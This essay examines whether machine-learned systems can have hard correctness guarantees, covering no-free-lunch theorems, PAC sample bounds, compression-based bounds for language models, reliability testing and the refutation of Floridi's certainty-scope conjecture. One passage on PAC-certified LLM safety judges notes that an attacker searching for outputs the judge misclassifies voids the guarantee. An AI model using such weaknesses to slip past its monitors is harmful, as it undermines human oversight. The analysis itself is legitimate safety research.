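# Can systems that learn from examples carry hard correctness guarantees?

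## What it means to guarantee a learned system

Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of having a programmer write its rules by hand. To sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a programmer collects labelled photographs and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. Today the model is usually a neural network with millions or billions of numerical settings. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots are all built this way. They are useful because they also give answers for inputs that were not among the examples. Researchers call doing this well generalization.

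Many people believe that a system that learns from examples must sometimes be wrong, however good its training, because its answers on new inputs go beyond the evidence. Conventional software doesn't have this limitation. For example, a mathematician can prove that a sorting routine returns a sorted list for every input list. If this view is right, no learned system can carry such a guarantee, and anyone who uses one to control an aircraft's brakes must rely on error rates alone.

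In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write that a trained model "almost surely does not satisfy the objective function", however well its developers specified that objective, and that in computer vision "misclassified images must exist". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage Willison (2024) quoted on his weblog, make the weaker claim that perfect accuracy is "intrinsically hard to achieve" for systems based on statistical learning. The philosopher Luciano Floridi expressed the stronger claim mathematically, conjecturing that a system with wide scope must make errors, but his conjecture was later refuted.

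### From "can be wrong" to "must be wrong"

The informal argument is that many rules agree with every example in a finite training set but disagree elsewhere. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) treats this as trivially true of any data. The learning algorithm has to return one of these rules. Since the examples alone don't separate the right rule from the others, the rule it returns can be wrong on an input outside the training set.

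All of that is correct, but it shows only what can happen. Showing that it must happen requires another premise, either that the algorithm never finds the right rule or that only the examples are available to rule out alternatives. A toy case shows how much the conclusion depends on this premise.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David) introduces learning with a naive spam filter. The filter stores every e-mail the user has marked as spam and trashes a new one only if it exactly matches a stored one. It doesn't generalize, so any spam with new wording gets through.

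Now shrink e-mail until the whole problem fits on a page. Suppose the filter receives only four yes-or-no facts about each message: whether it contains a link, whether the sender is in the user's address book, whether it mentions money and whether it has an attachment. An *input* is one combination of answers, so there are 2⁴ = 16 inputs. The *specification*, the precise statement of what counts as a correct output for each input, is that a message is spam exactly when it contains a link and the sender is not in the address book. The *training set* consists of four labelled messages:

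| Link | Known sender | Money | Attachment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | spam |
| yes | no | yes | yes | spam |
| no | no | no | no | legitimate |
| yes | yes | no | no | legitimate |

Twelve inputs remain unseen. Of the 65,536 possible ways to label sixteen inputs, 4,096 agree with these four examples, and an algorithm that picked among them at random would almost certainly make mistakes. But learning algorithms choose from a *hypothesis class*, a restricted set of rules. Suppose this class contains only rules that, for each of the four facts, require a yes, require a no or ignore the fact, and that mark a message as spam when it meets every requirement. There are 3⁴ = 81 such rules. The two spam messages differ on money and attachment, so a rule that marks both as spam has to ignore those facts. The message without a link and the message from a known sender each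 differ from a spam message in only that one fact, so the rule can't ignore links or the address book. Only one of the 81 rules fits all four examples, and it is the specification. The resulting filter is right on all sixteen inputs, including two kinds of spam that the memorising filter would have delivered.

So generalization without error is possible, but it depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the true rule lies in the hypothesis class. Suppose the user also counts any message from a stranger that mentions money as spam, whether or not it contains a link. The four training labels would not change, so the algorithm would return the same rule. That rule would now be wrong, and the training data would contain no evidence of the error. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this kind of vulnerability.

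Maier and colleagues take a more careful route to "must" than the informal argument does. They start from a model's expected loss, a numerical score for how bad its answers are on average, and split the gap between that loss and the best achievable one into three terms, none of which can be negative:

$$\text{excess loss} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{optimization error}$$

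Approximation error arises when the hypothesis class lacks the best rule, estimation error when finite data make the wrong member of the class look best, and optimization error when the algorithm stops short of the best fit to the data. A model meets its objective only if all three are zero, and Maier and colleagues hold that in practice none of them is. The decomposition is sound, but the claim about practice is an observation about large models and messy data, probably a fair one, and not a theorem about learning. In the toy case, all three errors are zero because the class contains the rule, four examples single it out, and a search through 81 candidates finds it.

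Loss also measures something different from the number of mistakes. Networks usually train on a loss that keeps falling as the probability assigned to the correct label rises. A classifier that assigns 90 percent probability to the correct label for every image therefore still has some excess loss, even though it misclassifies no images.

### Average error and worst-case error

How often a spam filter errs depends on what arrives in the inbox. A *distribution* specifies how likely each input is. Statistical learning theory usually assumes that the examples and the later inputs are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Some methods need only a weaker condition, that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. For example, messages read one by one from a shuffled archive of 1,000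 are exchangeable but not independent, because each spam message makes the next one slightly less likely to be spam.

For a rule *h* and a distribution *D* over inputs *X* with correct labels *Y*, the average error is the probability of a mistake on a random input:

$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,h(X) \neq Y\,]$$

*Worst-case error* is the error on the input where the system does worst. If a spam filter is wrong on just one of the sixteen inputs, a combination found in one message in 10,000, its average error is 0.01 percent and its worst-case error is 100 percent. Once spammers discover that combination, they will send little else, and the average error will rise towards 100 percent. This change in the messages is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained or calibrated on.

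György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) state in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that the highest average error over all possible input distributions equals the worst-case error, so a system that withstands every shift in distribution is one that is right on every input. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, failed to learn how to solve simple reasoning problems. Although the architecture could represent the correct rule, the trained models could score perfectly on new problems from the training distribution without having learned it, and still fall to chance level on problems from another distribution.

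*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) bases a sweeping objection on this. It argues that human affairs are non-ergodic, which means roughly that a sample of the past doesn't fix how often things will happen later. It concludes that the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training, so a small training error guarantees nothing. A *statistical guarantee* is a proved limit on how often errors occur, given an assumption about how the data arise. The objection has real force against this kind of guarantee because a shift in the distribution removes the assumption. A *hard guarantee* is a proved statement that a property holds for every input in a stated set, with no probability of error. It doesn't depend on the distribution, so a shift within the set doesn't affect it. The sixteen-input filter stays correct however often spammers use each of the sixteen inputs.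 If they start hijacking accounts in the user's address book, the filter still meets its specification, but the specification no longer describes what the user wants.

### Errors that no predictor can remove

Some error is irreducible because the input doesn't always determine the right answer, a problem that has little to do with generalization. Suppose 70 percent of subscribers mark a certain newsletter as spam and 30 percent want to keep it. A filter that receives only the text has to give them all the same answer, so it disagrees with at least 30 percent of them. Training it on a million more labeled copies of the newsletter would give a more precise estimate of that share but wouldn't lower the minimum error.

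Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025) study this floor in *The Art of Misclassification* and propose a way to estimate it from data. Their simplest example is a fair coin, which no model of any size can predict. In another, each case is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and belongs to one class with probability *x* and to the other with probability 1 − *x*. The best rule picks the more likely class and, averaged over the interval, is right three times in four. When they trained networks on this problem, a large six-layer network did worse than a small three-layer one, even with plenty of data. Carlos Gershenson, a co-author, wrote about the theme for general readers in The Conversation's *AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate* (2025).

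Some errors are unavoidable when classes overlap like these, but the minimum error rate depends on what information the predictor receives. If the filter receives the subscriber's past choices along with the newsletter, much of the 30 percent may disappear. Where a specification fixes the correct answers for each input, the minimum is zero. György and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that error-free performance on all new data is impossible where only data define the answer, as in image or speech recognition. In deductive reasoning, the rules determine which answers are correct, so perfection is at least a coherent goal.

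Error from too little data is different because more data can fix it. With only the two spam messages, four of the 81 rules still fit, and the algorithm may choose a bad one; adding the two legitimate messages fixes this. An occasional misclick in labelling belongs in the same category, since the specification still has a correct answer and enough further examples can outweigh the mistake.

### Procedure, model and system

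A guarantee can apply to the learning procedure before it receives any data, to the trained model it produces, or to the whole system that contains the model. Arguments about irreducible error often fail to distinguish among these.

Classical learning theory concerns the procedure. Its central result, as Sterkenburg and colleagues present it, covers hypothesis classes of finite capacity, where capacity measures how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary data. For any tolerance ε and any δ above zero, there is a number of examples *m* such that, whatever the distribution *D*,

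$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\big[\,|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } h \text{ in the class}\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here *S* is a training set of *m* independent examples, and *L_S(h)* is the share of them that *h* gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of *S*, the error on the examples lies within ε of the error on new inputs. The bound can fail for an unlucky training set, and even when it holds, it doesn't identify which inputs *h* will get wrong. For modern deep networks, the hypothesis classes are so large that bounds of this kind become vacuous.

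None of this limits what someone can establish about a particular model once it exists. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a model which has stopped learning is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same output. Such a model is either correct, meaning it matches the true function on every input, or it is not. For the toy filter, a short program can run through all sixteen inputs and compare each output with the specification. The result is a *certificate*, which shows that a property holds for one system on a stated set of inputs. The check is conclusive however the algorithm chose the filter's rule, even if it picked blindly from the 4,096 candidates. Nobody can enumerate all photographs, so larger models need proofs that cover many inputs at once.

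A system can also have a property that its model lacks. If one line of ordinary code delivers every message from a known sender, whatever the model outputs, the system will never trash such a message. Or the system can use *abstention*, which means declining to answer, and show doubtful messages to the user.

Pai works through a statistical example, an aircraft braking system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted area. A network searches camera images for no-entry signs, and the safety target is fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The network may miss the sign in as many as one image in ten. The surrounding software collects twelve images and confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection, so the component fails only when seven or more images are misses. If misses are independent, that probability is

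$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\,0.9^{\,12-i}\approx 0.00005$$

or 1 in 20,000, comfortably inside the target. But consecutive video frames resemble each other, and Pai concedes that they aren't independent. He uses the formula only to set the requirements and insists that engineers verify the finished system on realistic, correlated data. The caveat matters a great deal. If all twelve frames succeed or fail together, the chance of a missed sign goes back to one in ten, 500 times the target.

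### Five questions

The word "guarantee" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the property, the inputs it covers, the assumptions, the remaining probability of failure, and what it takes to obtain the guarantee. These details differ greatly between the toy filter and the sign detector.

| | Sixteen-input filter | Pai's sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Output matches the specification | Software confirms a no-entry sign |
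| Inputs | All sixteen | Taxi operations with a sign present |
| Assumptions | The four facts are accurate | Working camera, uncorrupted data, independent misses, stable distribution |
| Failure left | None | Target: under 2 in 10,000 per operation |
| Cost | Sixteen checks | About 26,400 independent test images |

The last figure comes from Pai's calculation of how many images are needed to estimate the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being further off. Halving that margin would require four times as many images. Meeting a guarantee can also make a system less useful. A filter that delivers everything is guaranteed never to trash a legitimate message, but no one would install it because it blocks no spam.

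## No-free-lunch theorems and how many examples a guarantee needs

The toy spam filter found the right rule because its hypothesis class contained that rule and few others. In the 1990s David Wolpert worked out what happens without such a restriction, when the right rule could be any labelling of the inputs. His result and several related ones are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. These theorems are correct, but they don't prove that learned systems must make mistakes. Writers often cite them as if they did.

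### When every labelling is equally likely

Wolpert's theorem concerns the error on inputs outside the training set. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and two labels. Average over every possible true labelling *f*, with equal weight on each. Then every learning algorithm *A* has the same expected error on the unseen inputs, whichever inputs the training set *S* covers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim U}\big[\,L_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\,\big]=\tfrac12$$

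Tossing a coin for each unseen input would do equally well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features. A spam filter that receives three facts about each message works the same way. There are 2³ = 8 inputs, and suppose the user has labelled five of them. The other three have eight possible labellings, all consistent with the training set. Whatever the algorithm predicts for those three inputs, one labelling agrees with it everywhere, three disagree with it on one input, three on two inputs, and one on all three. The average number of errors is

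$$\frac{1\cdot 0+3\cdot 1+3\cdot 2+1\cdot 3}{8}=1.5$$

which is half of three. The calculation makes no use of how the algorithm chose its predictions. An algorithm that continues every pattern it finds averages 1.5 errors, and so does one that reverses every pattern.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever model does best on held-out data, would then be no more justified than choosing the model that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading because the average weights all labellings equally. This is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each input, so the five known labels carry no information about the other three. The premise therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies the same crucial step: for every distribution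 on which a classifier does well, there is an inverse one on which it does badly, and the average gives both equal weight.

Treating every labelling as equally likely is a strange assumption to make about real problems. With twenty yes-or-no facts there are 1,048,576 inputs, and the number of ways to label them has more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of those labellings cannot be described more briefly than by listing every label. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a Bayesian statistician who wants to avoid any bias would have to start from this uniform prior. Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), gives the more informative result that how well an algorithm generalizes depends on how closely its biases match the actual distribution of target functions.

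The theorem also allows for a learner that makes no errors. In each of the eight cases above, some algorithm gets all three unseen inputs right, but no single algorithm can do so in all eight.

### A bad case for every learner

The textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doesn't average over labellings. Take any learning algorithm *A* and give it *m* random examples, where *m* is less than half the number of inputs. Then there is a distribution *D* for which some rule has zero error and yet

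$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\big[\,L_D(A(S))\ge \tfrac18\,\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac17$$

In *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, Hirata (2025) turned the theorem into a formal proof that a computer can check line by line. The argument itself is short:

1. Choose 2*m* inputs, make them equally likely, and label each by tossing a fair coin.
2. A training set of *m* examples covers at most half of these inputs. On each of the others the algorithm has an even chance of being wrong, so its expected error over all the coin tosses and training sets is at least 1/4.
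3. An average can't exceed its largest term, so some particular labelling *f* gives an expected error of at least 1/4. That labelling is the bad case.
4. Let *p* be the probability that the error reaches 1/8. Since the error never exceeds 1, its mean is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8. The mean is at least 1/4, which forces *p* ≥ 1/7.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the same argument to prove a version with 1/10 in both places.

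The bad distribution depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns *f* would make no errors on it. So the theorem rules out a universal learner, but it doesn't identify any problem on which all learners fail.

Like Wolpert's theorem, this version places no restriction on the true rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user supplies. It is reasonable to ask such an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to that class, and there are proofs in learning theory that minimizing training error does this while maximizing it doesn't. The theorems don't conflict with this, though realizability still has to hold.

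### How many examples a finite class needs

Once the user has fixed a class of rules, a simple calculation gives the number of examples needed. It comes from the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The calculation assumes that the class *H* is finite and contains the true rule (realizability), and that the examples are i.i.d. The algorithm returns any rule that fits all *m* examples.

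Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

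With that many examples, the returned rule has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Now extend the spam filter from four facts to twenty, with rules of the same form as before. Logicians call such rules conjunctions. There are 3²⁰ of them, about 3.5 billion, and ln 3²⁰ ≈ 21.97. For an error of at most 1 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, so

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{21.97+6.91}{0.01}\approx 2{,}900$$

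For ε = 10⁻⁹ the same formula gives about 29 billion.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class's size, but it depends heavily on the error target, and a better proof wouldn't change that. Suppose two rules in the class differ only on one kind of message, which makes up one message in a billion. An algorithm that never receives such a message can't determine which rule is right, and it needs about 6.9 billion random draws to have a 99.9 percent chance of receiving at least one.

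The filter has only 1,048,576 possible inputs. Labelling each of them once would determine the rule with certainty, using far fewer labels than 29 billion random examples. Random sampling needs more examples because it keeps returning common messages and may never return the rare ones.

### Choosing the examples

A learner that can choose which messages to ask about needs far fewer examples. It starts with one message that the user has marked as spam, changes only one of its twenty facts, and asks the user to label the altered message. If the altered message is legitimate, the rule requires the original value of that fact; otherwise, the rule ignores the fact. After twenty such questions, one for each fact, the learner knows the whole rule, and the filter is right on all 1,048,576 inputs.

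*Exact learning* requires correctness on every input, which is a hard guarantee with no δ and no ε. György and colleagues credit Dana Angluin's 1988 work with defining this goal.

The guarantee holds only if the true rule is a conjunction and every answer is correct, since a single wrong answer produces a wrong rule. The learner also needs a spam message to start from. If the rule fixes all twenty facts, only one input in 1,048,576 is spam, and a learner without an example could ask about nearly all of them before finding it.

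A learner that can't choose its examples can still have a guarantee that holds for any sequence of messages, including one that an adversary designs. The *halving algorithm* keeps a list of every rule that agrees with the labels so far, and predicts each new label by majority vote among them. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and the algorithm deletes them. The true rule always stays on the list, so the number of mistakes is at most

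$$\log_2 3^{20}\approx 31.7$$

and therefore at most 31, over a thousand messages or a trillion.

Keeping track of 3.5 billion rules is impractical, but for conjunctions another method needs less computation and has an even lower limit on mistakes. It starts with a rule that makes all forty possible requirements. This rule requires every fact to be both true and false, so it marks nothing as spam. Each time the rule misses a spam message, the method deletes the requirements that the message violates. The first miss removes twenty requirements, and every later miss removes at least one. The method never deletes a requirement that the true rule has, so it never marks a legitimate message as spam. It therefore makes at most 21 mistakes.

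A shift in the distribution can't affect a mistake bound, because the proof assumes nothing about the distribution. But the mistakes can come at any time. A filter might run correctly for ten years and then make its twenty-first mistake on the most important message. That is tolerable for a spam filter but not for an aircraft's brakes, unless the learner can decline to answer when its remaining rules disagree.

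### Classes with infinitely many rules

Many useful classes are infinite, such as the set of rules that mark a message as spam if it contains more than *t* links per hundred words, where *t* can be any number. The logarithm of the class size is then infinite, so the bound above is useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the logarithm with what is now called the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The threshold rules have VC dimension 1. They can give one message either label, but with two messages they can't mark the one with fewer links per hundred words as spam and the other as legitimate.

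The VC dimension of conjunctions over twenty yes-or-no facts is 20. Given the twenty messages that each have exactly one yes, a conjunction can mark any group of them as spam and the rest as legitimate by requiring a no on each fact that is a yes in a message outside the group. No set of 21 messages can be split in every possible way by conjunctions.

On such a set, the class doesn't restrict the labels, so the no-free-lunch argument applies unchanged. If the VC dimension is *d* and the learner has fewer than *d*/2 examples, some rule in the class and some distribution give an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The requirement is much larger when the distribution puts nearly all of the probability on one of the *d* inputs and divides about 8ε among the others. Random examples then rarely include the others, but the learner has to see a large share of them to get its error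 below ε, which takes on the order of *d*/ε draws. For conjunctions and ε = 10⁻⁹, that is roughly a billion examples, whatever the algorithm. If *d* is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough for all distributions.

### Bounds for large language models

Bounds based on the VC dimension are the ones that become vacuous for deep networks: they guarantee nothing better than, say, an error of at most 100 percent. Recent work gets around this by measuring the particular model that training produced instead of the whole class. Suppose an agreed code can describe the rule *h* in *C*(*h*) bits. Instead of dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among the rules, give each rule a share of δ · 2^(−*C*(*h*)), so that rules with short descriptions get more. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. This leads to

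$$L_D(h)\ \le\ L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root appears because the rule no longer has to fit every example. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) summarises the idea as training error plus compressibility. However large the class, a model that fits the data and has a short description will generalize.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, applied a refined version of the bound to Pythia, a family of openly available language models with up to 12 billion parameters. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss is measured in nats. In a typical case the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound adds about 1.8, for a total of 3.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7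 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to about 45. The total is well below the roughly 11 nats that uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 would give, so the bound is not vacuous.

These results were limited by the length of the model's description, which Finzi and colleagues obtained by rounding each parameter to a few bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter description. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data picks among them. The description records only the picks, and anyone who has it and the random seed can repeat the training and rebuild the student. The picks take few bits to record when student and teacher nearly agree. For models trained with the usual balance of size and data, the description takes around one bit per parameter, and less as models grow. The resulting bounds are the tightest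 so far for language models with billions of parameters.

In both cases, the guarantee covers the student or the rounded copy, and it might not hold for the original model, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. A low next-token loss also doesn't make a model's statements true, since false sentences can be likely text.

Two papers from 2026 bound something closer to correctness. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks where a program can check the answer. Only the change to the model has to be described, because the base model was fixed beforehand. They first trained a teacher without restrictions, then transferred its skill to a student whose update consists of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For translating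 questions into database queries, the update fits in 7,987 bits, about a kilobyte, and there were 2.5 million training examples. With 95 percent confidence, the student's accuracy on new questions from the same distribution is at least 56 percent. Its measured accuracy was 64 percent, and the base model's was 4 percent. Across four domains, the students kept 84 to 97 percent of the teachers' accuracy.

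Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. Developers increasingly use such judges to monitor AI agents. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled examples, ordinary fine-tuning gave only a vacuous guarantee, that the error rate would be at most 100 percent. Drastically compressing the fine-tuning update lowered that limit to between 16.9 and 22.6 percent, depending on the judge, but raised the error on test data by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

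More data wouldn't improve those certificates much. The smallest updates take only 80 bits, so with 300,000 examples the formula above adds about one percentage point to the training error. Most of the certified error therefore comes from mistakes the judges actually make. With the 792 examples in the study's smallest dataset, the same 80 bits would add about 19 points.

A monitor that may misjudge one output in five is a weak safeguard on its own, and the certificate has strict conditions. Lamb and colleagues require the monitored model, its system prompt and the distribution of users' prompts to stay the same after certification. An attacker who searches for outputs that the judge misclassifies violates the last condition. The base model must also be independent of the certification data, which is hard to establish when the data are public, because the model may have been trained on them.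 Zhu and colleagues' bounds also fail under distribution shift, unless labelled data from the new distribution are available. Their models trained in the other three domains had a guaranteed accuracy below 13 percent on database queries.

### Testing for rare failures

Testing a finished system avoids the need to describe it, but the cost still grows as 1/ε. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* after *n* trials without a failure is the value at which this probability drops to 0.05:

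$$p\ \approx\ \frac{\ln 20}{n}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the PAC bound for a class with a single rule and δ = 0.05.

A common target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing that a system meets it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. They also found that extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs would still require excessive testing.

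Redundancy would reduce the testing needed if programs failed independently. Three separately written programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would then all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and testing each program to the 1,000-hour standard takes about 3,000 hours. But their independence is in doubt, as it was for the consecutive video frames in Pai's braking system. Ruling out a shared failure at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by experiment would again take billions of hours.

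Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". He had studied the question with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993. A Bayesian calculation shows why the evidence accumulates so slowly. If all failure rates seem equally plausible before testing, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is only one half. Even moderate confidence about the next billion hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure, or some other reason to trust the system.

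Testing can show that a system meets a less extreme target. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that takes 12 million hours, which a large fleet can accumulate in a few years. The aviation target requires 250 times as many hours. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the company retrains the driving software, because the earlier miles are evidence about a different system.

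## Floridi's conjecture that wide scope forces error, and its refutation

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposed a limit much broader than the no-free-lunch theorems. He conjectured that for every AI system, learned or hand-written, the more varied the inputs and outputs it handles, the less certain its answers can be. If he were right, no system with broad abilities could carry a hard guarantee of correctness, but the inequality he published is false.

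### Certainty and scope

Floridi starts from a familiar contrast. A pocket calculator follows explicit rules, and engineers can prove that its answers are right, but it only does arithmetic. A language model such as GPT-4 accepts almost any text, and its developers can offer only statistical evidence that its answers are good. To make this precise, he treats a system *M* as a function *f_M* from a set of inputs *I* to a set of outputs *O*, and writes Spec(*x*) for the correct output on input *x*. The system's certainty is

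$$C(M)=1-\sup_{x\in I}\Pr[\,f_M(x)\neq \mathrm{Spec}(x)\,]$$

The symbol sup stands for the highest value over all inputs, so certainty is one minus the worst-case error. A system that always gives the same output for the same input has certainty 1 if it is right on every input and 0 if it is wrong on any. Only systems that behave randomly can score in between. Floridi also describes *C* as a provable bound, but the formula doesn't include provability. A system that happens to be right on every input has certainty 1 even if nobody can prove it is.

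The system's scope is

$$S(M)=K(I)+K(O)$$

where *K* is the *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the list itself will print them.

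The conjecture is that there is a constant *k*, greater than 0, less than 1 and the same for all systems, such that every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

$$C(M)\cdot S(M)\le k$$

A system with perfect certainty could then have a scope of at most *k*, and any system with a larger scope would make errors that "no amount of training or engineering can eliminate".

Floridi cites four bodies of research in support:

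- In symbolic AI, Brachman and Levesque showed in 1987 that reasoning gets harder as a logical language becomes more expressive. This limits how fast or how completely a program can reason, but a program that runs out of time can stop without giving a wrong answer.
- The no-free-lunch theorems rule out an algorithm that beats all others on every problem, but they don't concern a system built for one broad problem.
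- In PAC learning, the number of examples needed grows with the capacity of the hypothesis class. That is a different quantity from the complexity of the input and output sets.
- Work on formal verification, which means proving properties of programs mathematically, includes theorems that no algorithm can verify every program. This is the most relevant of the four.

All of this makes the intuition plausible, but none of it leads to the inequality.

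Kolmogorov complexity is also an odd measure of scope, because it measures how hard a set is to describe, not how much the set contains. A very short program can print every possible text of up to a million characters, so the set of all prompts that fit into a language model has low complexity. Yet Floridi gives GPT-4 as his example of a system with very large scope. By contrast, a set of 1,000 random ten-digit phone numbers has a complexity of nearly 25,000 bits. *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025) also points out that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so engineers and regulators could never work out a system's scope.

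### The disproof

Floridi invited others to prove or refute the conjecture, and Immediato (2025) refuted it in *No Universal Hyperbola*. The conjecture doesn't specify which of the two standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity it uses, so the disproof covers both.

*Prefix complexity* allows only programs written in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another. In this case the conjecture contradicts itself:

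1. The empty program, with zero bits, would be the beginning of every other program, so the code can't include it. Every program therefore has at least one bit.
2. It follows that *K*(*I*) and *K*(*O*) are each at least 1, so every system has a scope of at least 2.
3. If *C* is at least 1/2, the conjecture requires *S* ≤ *k*/*C* ≤ 2*k*, which is less than 2.

So under this version, no system can have a certainty of 1/2 or more, which excludes much more than perfect systems. Even a spam filter that tosses a fair coin for each message violates the bound, because its certainty is exactly 1/2.

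*Plain complexity* drops the condition on the code, so the minimum of two bits no longer holds. For this case, Immediato constructs a counterexample. There are only finitely many programs up to any given length but infinitely many finite sets, so for any chosen number, some output set has a complexity above it. Immediato takes such a set, any finite set of inputs, and any specification that assigns an output to each input, then defines the system to be identical to the specification. Because both sets are finite, a lookup table can implement the system. Its certainty is 1, and its scope can be arbitrarily large.

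For example, suppose a phone directory lists 1,000 customers with random numbers and returns the right number for each name. Then *C* · *S* is nearly 25,000, while the conjecture requires it to be less than 1. Raising *k* wouldn't help, because a long enough directory would exceed any fixed limit. Immediato points out that scope is measured in bits while *k* is a pure number, so someone could divide every scope by a large constant. That would remove the contradiction for prefix complexity, but a long enough directory could still exceed the bound.

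A defender of the conjecture could reply that a lookup table isn't "sufficiently expressive", a phrase Floridi uses to exclude trivial devices but doesn't define. Immediato applies the phrase to any system that assigns an output to every member of a finite input set, and argues that excluding these systems would also exclude the finite systems that motivated the conjecture. That seems right, since a language model with a limited input length is a function on a finite set. The inequality would still fail if the system had to be learned. The spam filter that learns its rule from twenty questions is right on every input, and its scope is at least 2 under prefix complexity.

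Still, the disproof is less informative than Floridi had hoped. He wrote that a refutation would reveal an unexplored kind of design that combines provable certainty with broad scope. The lookup table is correct because its specification and its behaviour are the same by definition. That doesn't help with photographs, because nobody can write down the specification for them.

The informal trade-off could still hold in other forms. PAC bounds include a trade-off between the capacity of a hypothesis class and the error a learner can guarantee, but more data loosens it, so it isn't a universal constant. Floridi suspected that his conjecture would turn out to be an empirical regularity. That fairly describes today's engineering, since there are correctness proofs for small controllers but none for chatbots.

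Floridi's own examples suggest one way around his conjecture. He contrasts Coq, which checks formal proofs, with AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs without any guarantee. Suppose AlphaCode had to supply a Coq proof with each program, and the combined system released only programs whose proofs passed. This system could accept the same range of problems as AlphaCode alone and would never release a program that violated its formal specification. But it would often release nothing, which is an error under Floridi's definition whenever a correct program exists.

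### Accuracy, trust and self-reference

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct, though it may abstain on any problem. It is *trusted* if a group of people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has a nonzero chance of solving each problem that a person can provably solve.

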